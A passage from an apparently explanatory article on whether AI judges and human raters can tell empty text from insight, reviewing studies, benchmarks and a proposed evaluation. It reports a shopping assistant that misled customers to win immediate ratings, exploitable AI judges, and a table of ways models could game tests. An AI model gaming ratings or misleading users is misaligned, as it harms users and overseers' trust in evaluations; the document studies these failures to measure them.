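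Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP it was not clear to him that people are so very different from AI judges. Many people in the profundity studies also found depth in random sentences, which supports his view. But different readers are impressed by different things, while a developer may use a single AI judge for a million texts. Anyone who discovers what that judge rates highly can exploit it every time. Shevlin gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. Heilig worries that developers increasingly use models to judge one another's work during development, which could pass the same preferences on to later models.

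### "More creative" and "better"

Whether an AI judge detects nonsense can depend on the wording of the rating question. Nik Khah and Bahreini, whose work on predictable stories was discussed earlier, also used their two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as judges. They showed each model two stories, asked either which was more creative or which was better, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to answer "A".

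Before relying on these judges, the researchers checked that each one could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story, out of 60 pairs.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, initial training only | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitating example answers | 47% | 97% |
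| OLMo-2, after training on preferences | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, after training on checkable tasks | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, initial training only | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after training on preferences | 40% | 98% |

Both models could answer either question before further training, but afterwards every version failed when the question was about creativity. The trained OLMo-2 models mostly answered "A" regardless of the texts. After learning to imitate example answers, Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two permitted letters, so it was not confused about the format.

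Nik Khah and Bahreini think this model took "creative" to mean "unusual". Researchers usually define creativity as novelty and value, and scrambled text has plenty of novelty but no value. "Profound", "insightful" and "literary" also combine an impression with a judgement of worth, so a judge might rate only the impression there too, though Nik Khah and Bahreini did not test those words. It would be safer to ask separately whether a text makes sense and whether it is new.

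Judges avoided the worst failure when asked which text was "better", but this is an easy test. No judge reliably noticed when a story had been written for a completely different prompt; success rates were between 50% and 70%. A sentence such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" is also much harder to reject than scrambled words, because its grammar is correct.

Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories on the "better" question. With only ten writing prompts, however, the researchers could not rule out a shift of about five percentage points for the pairs that differed most. On the "creative" question, longer stories gained more of an advantage in both families.

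Preferring predictable stories would not always be a mistake. In a follow-up, the researchers made Zephyr's stories less predictable by increasing the randomness of its word choices. One resulting story included a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", followed by the question of how it could be missing from a map. The two researchers compared eight pairs of stories, some made this way and some chosen from ordinary output, and preferred the more predictable story in six.

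These models have seven billion parameters. Much larger judges may understand "creative" well, but they can have other biases. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stories by people and by AI, without indicating who had written them. Human evaluators rated the two sets about equally, but gave the AI stories slightly higher scores for authenticity and elaboration. The AI judges strongly preferred the AI stories. On some measures they gave every AI story the same score, even when different models had written them. A developer could not use those scores for training, because training requires finding the best of several AI stories.

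### Readers who prefer AI prose

Human readers also often prefer AI prose, though this depends on who is reading and how the model was trained. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, competed with three language models. They wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Marilynne Robinson and Haruki Murakami. Each writer and model received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the content required.

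The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on the author's complete books. Readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Three of the expert writers and five of 131 ordinary readers judged each pair, and the majority decided which passage won. Experts never judged their own work. The table shows how often the AI passage won on writing quality.

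| Readers | AI given instructions and samples | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |

The experts rejected the ordinary AI passages by a wide margin but preferred the fine-tuned ones. The ordinary readers leaned towards AI in both cases. Their 56% could be due to chance, but a larger version of the study found a clearer result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested 516 ordinary readers and found that they clearly preferred the AI writing for its quality.

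Ordinary readers and experts gave different reasons for their judgements. Ordinary readers tended to say that a passage "flows well" or was easier to follow, and they called passages moving or beautiful without explaining why. One complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace had unbearably long sentences, although Wallace is famous for writing very long sentences. Experts wrote more, quoted lines, and discussed the narrator's point of view or what an image added to the theme.

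Many of the ordinary readers therefore seem to have relied on ease of reading, much as people do when they judge whether a statement is true. After learning that a passage they had chosen came from AI, one expert admitted that they too had looked mainly for readability, and worried that they had passed over something more unusual.

Experts also agreed with each other much more than ordinary readers did. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), experts' agreement on quality was 0.41 for the ordinary AI passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. In the larger study, ordinary readers' agreement was only 0.08 and 0.12, respectively. Training a model on thousands of such readers' choices would average out most of their disagreement but keep their shared preference for easy prose.

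Part of what the experts disliked was recognisable AI style. When Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through AI-detection software, it flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the ordinary AI passages, experts were less likely to choose those the software rated as more AI-like, and features such as the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. Ordinary readers did not mark such passages down.

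### What a preference leaves open

The human and AI writers received the same summary of what to say, so neither could win by having a deeper idea. The experiment therefore cannot show that empty prose fools ordinary readers but not experts.

For example, the fine-tuned model's imitation of Robinson opens with "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing". Taken literally this is false, since being hungry is not the same as eating, though it could mean that imagining a pleasure is itself a pleasure. A reader might find the thought profound or pretentious, but the model did not come up with it unaided, because it was working from a summary of a passage by Robinson.

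A reader may prefer one of two essays because it explains the same idea more clearly, leaves out the difficult part, or contains a better idea, and researchers can't tell which from the vote alone. A vote against a text is no easier to interpret. Experts may reject a passage for its clichés, but a medical leaflet full of clichés can still give the right dose. Kitsch, which pleases its audience without changing what they understand, could win a comparison judged by experts or by other readers. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure what readers know or can do after reading.

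Readers also draw conclusions about the author from how much they like a text. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, five by people and five by AI, and then guessed whether a person or AI had written each one. Participants rated the AI poems higher. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person had written it, and this held for both the human and the AI poems.

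The same pattern appeared in a much larger online test with pictures. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. This held about equally for AI and human pictures.

Chen and colleagues suggest two main explanations. People may enjoy a work more when they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that it came from a mind with something to say. Their data cannot separate the two. If the second is right, a reader moved by an AI poem may credit it with an intention it never had, then look for the meaning an author with that intention would have put there. People did something similar when experimenters attached an admired speaker's name to nonsense.

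Telling readers who wrote a text introduces a bias of its own, so it does not solve the problem. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) cites experiments in journalism and science communication in which people rated identical articles as less meaningful and less trustworthy when they were labelled as machine-written.

### The "not X but Y" figure

Some phrasings can make an ordinary claim look like a discovery. An example of one that many readers now associate with chatbots is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) identifies this pattern as a form of epanorthosis, a classical figure of speech in which speakers strengthen, soften or retract what they have just said.

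The figure can be useful. When Cicero accused Catiline of plotting against Rome, he told the Senate, "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The second statement adds a fact that makes the first more shocking. "Whales are not fish but mammals" is also useful, because some people think whales are fish, and being a mammal has definite consequences, such as having to breathe air.

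The sentence about the course has neither advantage. Nobody was likely to object that it was only a course, and "a journey of transformation" doesn't describe what a customer would learn. The sentence is still structured like an insight, with a better view replacing a mistaken one, so the reader feels corrected without having been wrong. This may be why the figure of speech can feel revealing, although neither Boggia's essay nor the puzzle experiments tested whether it produces an aha moment.

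Boggia compared texts from three sizes of Claude with human writing of the same kinds, counting several versions of the figure per 10,000 words. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. There was no clear difference in argumentative essays, journalism or encyclopaedia articles. Boggia calls these results suggestive, since neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for making seven comparisons. The human speeches were by people such as Lincoln and Jefferson, so some of the gap in speeches may reflect a change in fashion.

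The evidence for academic writing is stronger. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the related phrase "rather than" in 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. Its rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words, or from about one use to seven in a 7,000-word paper. The phrase was even more common in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. The researchers could not tell how much of any 2026 paper a model had written, but few other explanations would fit such a large rise.

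Two of the researchers then read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. They marked almost none of the uses from 2019, but about one in ten from 2026. The annoying uses tended to describe the rejected alternative less favourably, and more often rejected a position that no competent author would hold. For instance, an author might write that a paper measures performance "rather than assuming it". The two readers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, so the judgement is partly a matter of taste.

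Boggia suspects that RLHF is the main cause, because raters tend to prefer confident, emphatic answers, but admits that this is an inference. Zamaraeva and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In public preference datasets, raters favoured answers that contained the construction. Publicly available reward models also scored a sentence higher with the construction than without it. Telling a model to be honest made it use the construction more, perhaps because disowning a claim seems candid.

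The researchers conjecture that the problem comes from rating one answer at a time. A single "rather than" can make an answer look careful, so a rater comparing two short answers may reward it. The drawback appears only over a longer text. If each use has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one of seven annoys them is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. This is close to what the two readers reported, as each found an annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers.

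Developers can suppress the figure fairly easily. In Boggia's tests in Italian, a one-line instruction cut it by between half and nearly three-quarters, and a small amount of further training removed it almost completely. But removing the phrase doesn't make the sentence more informative. "This course is a journey of transformation" is less irritating than the original but just as vague. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that a model trained to avoid one phrase would produce the same effect in another way, as long as raters keep rewarding it.

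## Tests that could tell empty text from insight

Researchers cannot tell from readers' votes alone whether a text has good content or just good wording. If they know in advance which texts are sound and which are empty, they can check whether readers rate the two differently.

### Why average ratings are not enough

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on ratings of insight, and experts sort samples of its texts into sound and empty ones. In this invented example, raters call 70% of the sound texts and 40% of the empty ones insightful before training, and 90% and 75% afterwards. If half the texts are sound, the share rated insightful rises from 55% to 82.5%, which looks like progress.

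Signal detection theory separates two things that this average combines. It assumes that each text gives the reader an impression of insight, and that the strength of the impression follows one bell curve for sound texts and another for empty ones. The reader calls a text insightful if the impression is above some threshold. Discrimination is then the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, known as d′ ("d prime"). *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives the formula:

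d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of sound texts that raters call insightful, and F is the share of empty texts that they call insightful. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound texts called insightful (H) | 70% | 90% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 1.282 |
| Empty texts called insightful (F) | 40% | 75% |
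| z(F) | −0.253 | 0.674 |
| **d′** | **0.78** | **0.61** |

Assuming the raters' threshold for calling a text insightful stayed the same, training made sound texts 0.76 standard deviations more impressive to them and empty texts 0.93. Because the empty texts gained more, raters became worse at telling the two kinds apart. The chance that a text they called insightful was sound fell from 64% before training to 55% after.

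Pennycook and colleagues measured discrimination by subtracting one average rating from another. This is better than using a single average, but the result depends on how people use the scale. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) uses essay marks to illustrate the problem. When Higham moved from Canada, where essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where about 62% is typical, he had to lower his first set of marks even though his opinion of the essays had not changed.

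They then calculate what happens when people rate true and false news on a seven-point scale and the two curves are always one standard deviation apart. If people use the whole scale, the average ratings differ by 1.00 point. If they mostly choose 1 or 7, the difference is 2.18 points, although they are no better at telling true from false. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It hardly changes in this invented example, falling from 0.71 to 0.67. Steyvers and colleagues used the AUC to measure trust in chatbots' answers.

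Studies of the online game Bad News show how ratings can mislead researchers. The game teaches players the tricks used to spread false news, and players rate false headlines as less reliable afterwards. But when researchers reanalysed the data, they found that, with two exceptions, players had become more suspicious of all headlines and no better at telling true from false. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, which used different headlines before and after the game. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated it with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets of headlines for half of them. Discrimination did not detectably change (d = 0.04), so the later headlines in the original study may have been easier to judge.

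Raters also differ in both discrimination and threshold. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports that people who are more receptive to bullshit tend to be worse at telling true information from false and more willing to accept both.

### Changing the substance but not the style

The most direct test of a rater uses texts that sound alike but differ in substance. For example:

- **Sound:** "Metals grow heavier when they burn because they take up oxygen from the air."
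- **False:** "Metals grow heavier when they burn because they give up oxygen to the air."
- **Nonsense:** "Metals grow wiser when they burn because they take up stillness from the air."

A rater who gives all three statements the same score is not responding to their content. A rater who rejects only the nonsense can recognise meaning but may not know the chemistry. Adding a dull truth, such as "Some metals are heavy", would show whether the rater also cares about learning something.

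Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used this kind of design to test AI judges of research ideas. They took 600 ideas from conference papers and used a language model to write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for instance by adding a grand vision. Others changed the substance. An enriched version added information, a flawed one had a weakness in its logic, and a hollow one lost its supporting detail but kept its persuasive tone.

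The AI judges gave the version with more substance a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs. When a good idea was written plainly and a weak one in impressive language, they scored the good idea higher 55.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so frequent ties could produce low percentages even if the judges didn't prefer the weak versions.

Ji and colleagues then trained a second model to identify each text's style and generate a warning to the judge not to reward it. This raised the two figures to 75.9% and 89.9%. The second model was trained on the same kinds of rewrite, so part of the improvement may come from recognising how the texts were altered. The model might help less with empty text that wasn't made by rewriting a good idea.

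Researchers can also use crude alterations to weed out unsuitable judges. The scrambled stories described earlier exposed several. Nik Khah and Bahreini also had their judges choose between a story and its first sentence alone, but every judge preferred the full story at least 95% of the time. Passing such an easy check is no evidence that a judge can recognise a hollow argument.

### Changing the style but not the substance

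Researchers can instead keep the content and change the wording, to see how much the wording affects a rater's judgment. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes two ways to do this with GPT-4o. In one, the model polishes both answers a judge will compare, without changing any facts or arguments. In the other, it makes only the worse answer about 50% longer by restating its points, so a judge that switches to that answer has rewarded padding.

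Changing the wording of a sentence often changes other things too. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the phrase "rather than". Deleting the clause that contains it also shortened the sentence, so they added a third version with a different clause of similar length and tone. The four reward models scored "rather than" somewhat higher than this replacement, although in sentences from 2019 papers the difference was clear for only two of them. The models most rewarded the clauses that had annoyed at least one human reader.

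Ji and colleagues measured the effect of style as the average gap between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a neutral paraphrase of it. The warnings about style reduced this gap only from 0.566 to 0.501. But the measure ignores the direction of each gap, so a judge whose scores vary at random would also do badly on it.

This test cannot show whether either version is worth reading, because both could be empty. A preference for one version may also be reasonable, because an explanation that is easier to follow helps readers. But it is a mistake if the rater was asked only whether the text is true.

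### Checking each claim

A checker can split a text into separate claims, look up each one and count how many are true. This catches invented claims that a rater would miss. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model do this for the political conversations in their study.

Whether a fact-check finds an error depends on which claims are checked. One news article in a study of AI writing quoted a climate scientist as saying that climate change is "like adding steroids to our weather". The comparison is reasonable, but the attribution was wrong. A checker who looked up only the claim about the weather would have missed the error.

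Scoring a text by its percentage of true claims can also favour empty text. Suppose one essay makes three claims, all true, and another of the same length makes twelve, of which eleven are true. The first scores 100% and the second 92%, although the reader can learn far more from the second. A sentence such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" contains no definite claim, so it doesn't lower the score. A better test would report how many true claims were new to the reader and how many claims were false.

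Even then, every claim in a misleading text may be true. The shopping assistant described earlier misled customers by leaving things out, and an argument can draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its true premises. Checkers have to ask what each claim is supposed to support and whether the text omits anything that would change the conclusion, which takes much more judgement than looking up a date.

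### Giving experts more time

One test is to give experts as long as they need to check a text. Their ratings should fall if the text's appeal depends on readers not checking it, and hold steady or even rise if the text is good.

To find the cause of any drop in ratings, researchers would have to vary expertise and time separately, because comparing hurried members of the public with unhurried experts changes both at once. A better design would randomly assign experts and non-experts to either two minutes or no time limit, making four groups. If only the experts' ratings fall when they have more time, the text probably contains faults that take knowledge to find. If everyone's ratings fall, rereading may be enough to find the faults. None of the chatbot experiments described so far made this comparison.

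Experts' judgments also reflect their tastes, as the reviews of research proposals showed. An expert who finds a text unconvincing may have found a mistake or may just dislike the approach, so researchers should ask the expert to name the specific fault and have someone else confirm it.

### Rating again after the outcome

Raters can also judge a text again once they know its consequences. Liang and colleagues used such hindsight ratings to train a second version of their shopping assistant. The simulated customer chose a product, learned whether it had the required feature and only then rated the conversation, so an assistant that falsely claimed the product had the feature could still make a sale but would no longer get a good rating.

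The outcomes in training were also simulated. Liang and colleagues argue that they need not be perfectly accurate, as long as they do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The product determines the simulated outcome, so the chatbot can't change it by raising the customer's expectations.

In the test with 200 people described earlier, half of them used this version:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
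|---|---|---|
| Service rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Service rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for how well the customer did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's ratings straight after the conversation barely differed between assistants, so you couldn't tell from them which assistant gave bad advice. The difference appeared once people knew what they had bought. Training on hindsight ratings also helped outside shopping, raising the average score for avoiding invented content on TrustLLM's general tests from 0.44 to 0.50.

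The human test covered only ten shopping scenarios, with ten people using each assistant in each scenario. The large differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could be smaller or larger for other products.

Many texts have no outcome as clear as a missing feature. Researchers can run a proposed experiment, and a reader can use an explanation of inflation to predict what a rise in interest rates will do. For a remark about consciousness, the best substitute may be to read a good critic's reply and then rate the remark again. This would show whether the reader still admires the remark after seeing an objection, though not whether the remark is true.

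### Questions that make no sense

All of these methods test a text or the people rating it. To test how a chatbot itself responds to empty text, researchers can ask it a question built on a nonsensical premise. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev and described on the website Arena, contains 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One refers to the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a board resolution, which is not a real legal concept. Three AI judges decide whether the chatbot clearly objected, partly objected or answered as if the question made sense.

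These are the shares of questions to which some of the models clearly objected in early 2026:

| Model | Clear objections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent version) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

The table suggests that resistance to nonsense depends on more than general ability, because models that were strong at other tasks differed widely in how well they resisted it. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. Companies have since released newer models, so the table doesn't show how current chatbots compare.

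Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on the published replies, argues that the test measures a style of refusal as well as the detection of nonsense. Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and a way to score it. All three judges counted this as a complete failure. A search for telltale phrases found that about 6% of the replies in the lowest category contained an explicit sign that the model had detected the problem. That is too few to explain most of the failures. The scoring also has a good defence, because a user who receives a detailed method for measuring something that doesn't exist may well use it, even if the model detected the problem.

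The scoring also makes the results on reasoning harder to interpret. With reasoning, some models wrote longer replies in which the answer overshadowed the objection, so a model could understand the problem better and still score worse. The judge from OpenAI also favoured OpenAI's models, scoring them an average of 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did on a scale from 0 to 2.

A more basic problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a chatbot that objected to every question would get a perfect score despite being useless. Higham and colleagues make the same criticism of a study in which people learned to spot manipulative statements but never saw an honest one.

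The remedy is to pair each nonsense question with a sensible one that uses a real but unfamiliar term. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chatbot A objects to 90% of the nonsense questions and 30% of the sensible ones, while chatbot B objects to 70% and 5%. A scores higher on the nonsense questions alone, but its d′ is 1.81 and B's is 2.17, so B is better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

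### Measuring slop

"Slop" is a popular word for poor-quality text that seems to come from AI. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with experience in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what they meant by the word, then grouped the answers into seven kinds of fault. Three professional copy-editors then looked for these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries.

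| Theme | Fault | Agreement (AC₁) | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Density: too little content for the length | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| | Relevance: material that is beside the point | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Quality of the information | Factuality: errors and inventions | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| | Bias: a one-sided or unsuitable perspective | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Quality of the style | Structure: repetition and stock patterns | 0.15 | 0.13 |
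| | Coherence: poor organisation | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| | Tone: wordy, unnatural or unsuitable language | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but they estimate chance differently. Shaib and colleagues prefer AC₁ because they consider it more reliable when editors use a label at different rates. The editors agreed fairly well about four of the faults by AC₁, but only slightly about any of the faults by κ.

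Pairs of editors often highlighted the same passages in the news articles, with an overlap of 64% to 80%. But the editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop overall (κ between −0.12 and 0.11). Their verdicts on short answers depended most on factual errors and poor structure, while their verdicts on news depended on tone, coherence, density, relevance and bias.

Measures of density can detect padding, but they cannot tell whether dense text means anything. Shaib and colleagues list two automatic measures. Token entropy is based on how unpredictable the words are to a language model. Propositional idea density is the number of ideas per word, which software estimates by counting verbs, adjectives and a few other types of word. By a rough count of this kind, "Newborn babies require constant attention" has three ideas in five words, or 0.60 per word. "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled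 abstract beauty" has four in six, or 0.67. The nonsense sentence therefore counts as denser, and its odd combinations of words would probably raise its entropy as well.

No combination of automatic measures predicted the editors' verdicts well. The best one used only grammatical features and had an AUC of 0.68, where guessing would give 0.50.

AI judges did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors but called only 3% to 8% of the texts slop, while people called about 35% slop. The models agreed with people no more than chance would predict, but people barely agreed with one another, so no judge could have matched them all.

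GPT-5 seemed to do better when it looked for one fault at a time. It found at least one fault in 80% of the news articles, and people found one in 82%. Shaib and colleagues conclude that it largely agreed with people about which articles had faults, but flagging articles at random would have done about as well. People had found faults in 81% of the articles that GPT-5 flagged, close to the 82% for all the articles.

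### When a test becomes a training target

Any of these tests could lose its value if developers trained a chatbot or an AI judge to pass it. The table gives a way to game each one and a partial defence.

| Test | How a model could pass without substance | Partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Same style, different substance | A judge learns to recognise traces left by the rewriting | Use several rewriters, including people, and plant new kinds of fault |
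| Same substance, different style | A judge gives every text the same score | Also test whether it notices changes in substance |
| Checking claims | A chatbot makes only safe, obvious claims | Count only claims that are new to readers |
| Experts with more time | A chatbot imitates the experts' jargon and caution | Change the experts and ask for specific faults |
| Hindsight ratings | A chatbot advises people not to act, so no mistake comes to light | Show people what they missed |
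| Nonsense questions | A chatbot objects to everything or memorises the questions | Add sound twins and keep most questions secret |
| Density measures | A chatbot fills its sentences with adjectives and rare words | Have people check the meaning |

The shopping experiment left this kind of opening, because people who bought nothing never learned whether they had missed a suitable product. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings apparently did not exploit this much, since its customers did well on average, but more training might have led it to.

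Keeping most of a test's prompts secret helps prevent models from memorising them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published only about 20% of the prompts in a test of simple tasks, and wrote the prompts in groups of four closely related variants. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they got all four variants right in only 85.8% of the groups. A test of nonsense questions could also keep most of its prompts secret and require a chatbot to recognise the fault in every version of a question.

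Secret questions can still influence training. If a developer tries 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best score on a secret test, the developer has selected for that score just as it might select for a high rating. A final test should therefore use questions that no earlier decision has relied on.

### A proposed evaluation

The test proposed below would check whether tuning a chatbot for insight makes its answers emptier, or makes the empty ones harder to spot. None of the studies described so far has carried out all of its steps.

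1. **Train two versions of one capable model.** The insight version learns from hurried readers' ratings of how insightful its answers are. The control version gets the same amount of training, but on ratings from experts who have checked the claims. The original model is the baseline.
2. **Collect answers.** All three models answer 400 new questions in subjects where experts can settle the main points, such as statistics, medicine and history. Fifty of the questions have nonsensical premises, and another fifty are their sound twins.
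3. **Check the answers.** Two experts, with no time limit and no information about which model wrote what, check every claim. They call an answer sound if its main point is true, well supported and new to most readers. A third expert settles disagreements.
4. **Ask readers for ratings.** Three hundred people rate answers of about 150 words for insight from 1 to 7, with one minute for each. Everyone reads ten sound and ten unsound answers from each model, in random order and all to different questions. Half of the answers, chosen at random, appear in a plain rewrite that keeps their content.
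5. **Test what readers learned.** Readers use some of the answers to predict the result in a new case. Another group makes the same predictions without reading anything. The readers then see the experts' verdicts and rate the answers again.

Readers should also see a few human-written texts, each in matched versions that are sound, false and nonsensical. If they can't tell even these versions apart, the conditions are too difficult for the experiment to detect a change.

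Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people for a 95% chance of detecting a d of 0.30 when comparing each person's scores before and after the game. The effect here could be slightly smaller. With ten sound and ten unsound answers from each model, chance alone would make the change in a reader's AUC vary with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a fall from 0.71 to 0.67, as in the invented example, would be a d of about 0.25. Detecting it would take about 210 readers, and 300 would leave some margin for differences between people. Because a single training run can give unusual results, researchers should repeat the whole experiment twice with newly trained models and new readers.

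The share of answers that are sound matters as much as how well raters tell sound answers from empty ones. Suppose tuning changes the raters' responses as in the invented example, but also raises the share of sound answers from 50% to 70%. An answer that raters call insightful would then have a 74% chance of being sound, up from 64%. Readers who trusted their impressions would be better off, even though they were worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

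The worry would gain support if the insight version's ratings rose while its share of sound answers fell, or if the AUC fell without enough extra sound answers to compensate. If the control version changed in the same way, further training in general would be a more likely cause than the ratings of insight.

Researchers should decide in advance what would count against the worry. A reasonable standard is that the insight version gets higher ratings in all three repetitions, gives at least as many sound answers as the original, and helps readers predict new cases at least as well. The AUC should also fall by less than 0.03. With 300 readers, the margin of error would be about 0.02 either way, so each repetition could rule out a fall of 0.03 or more if the measured change was close to zero.
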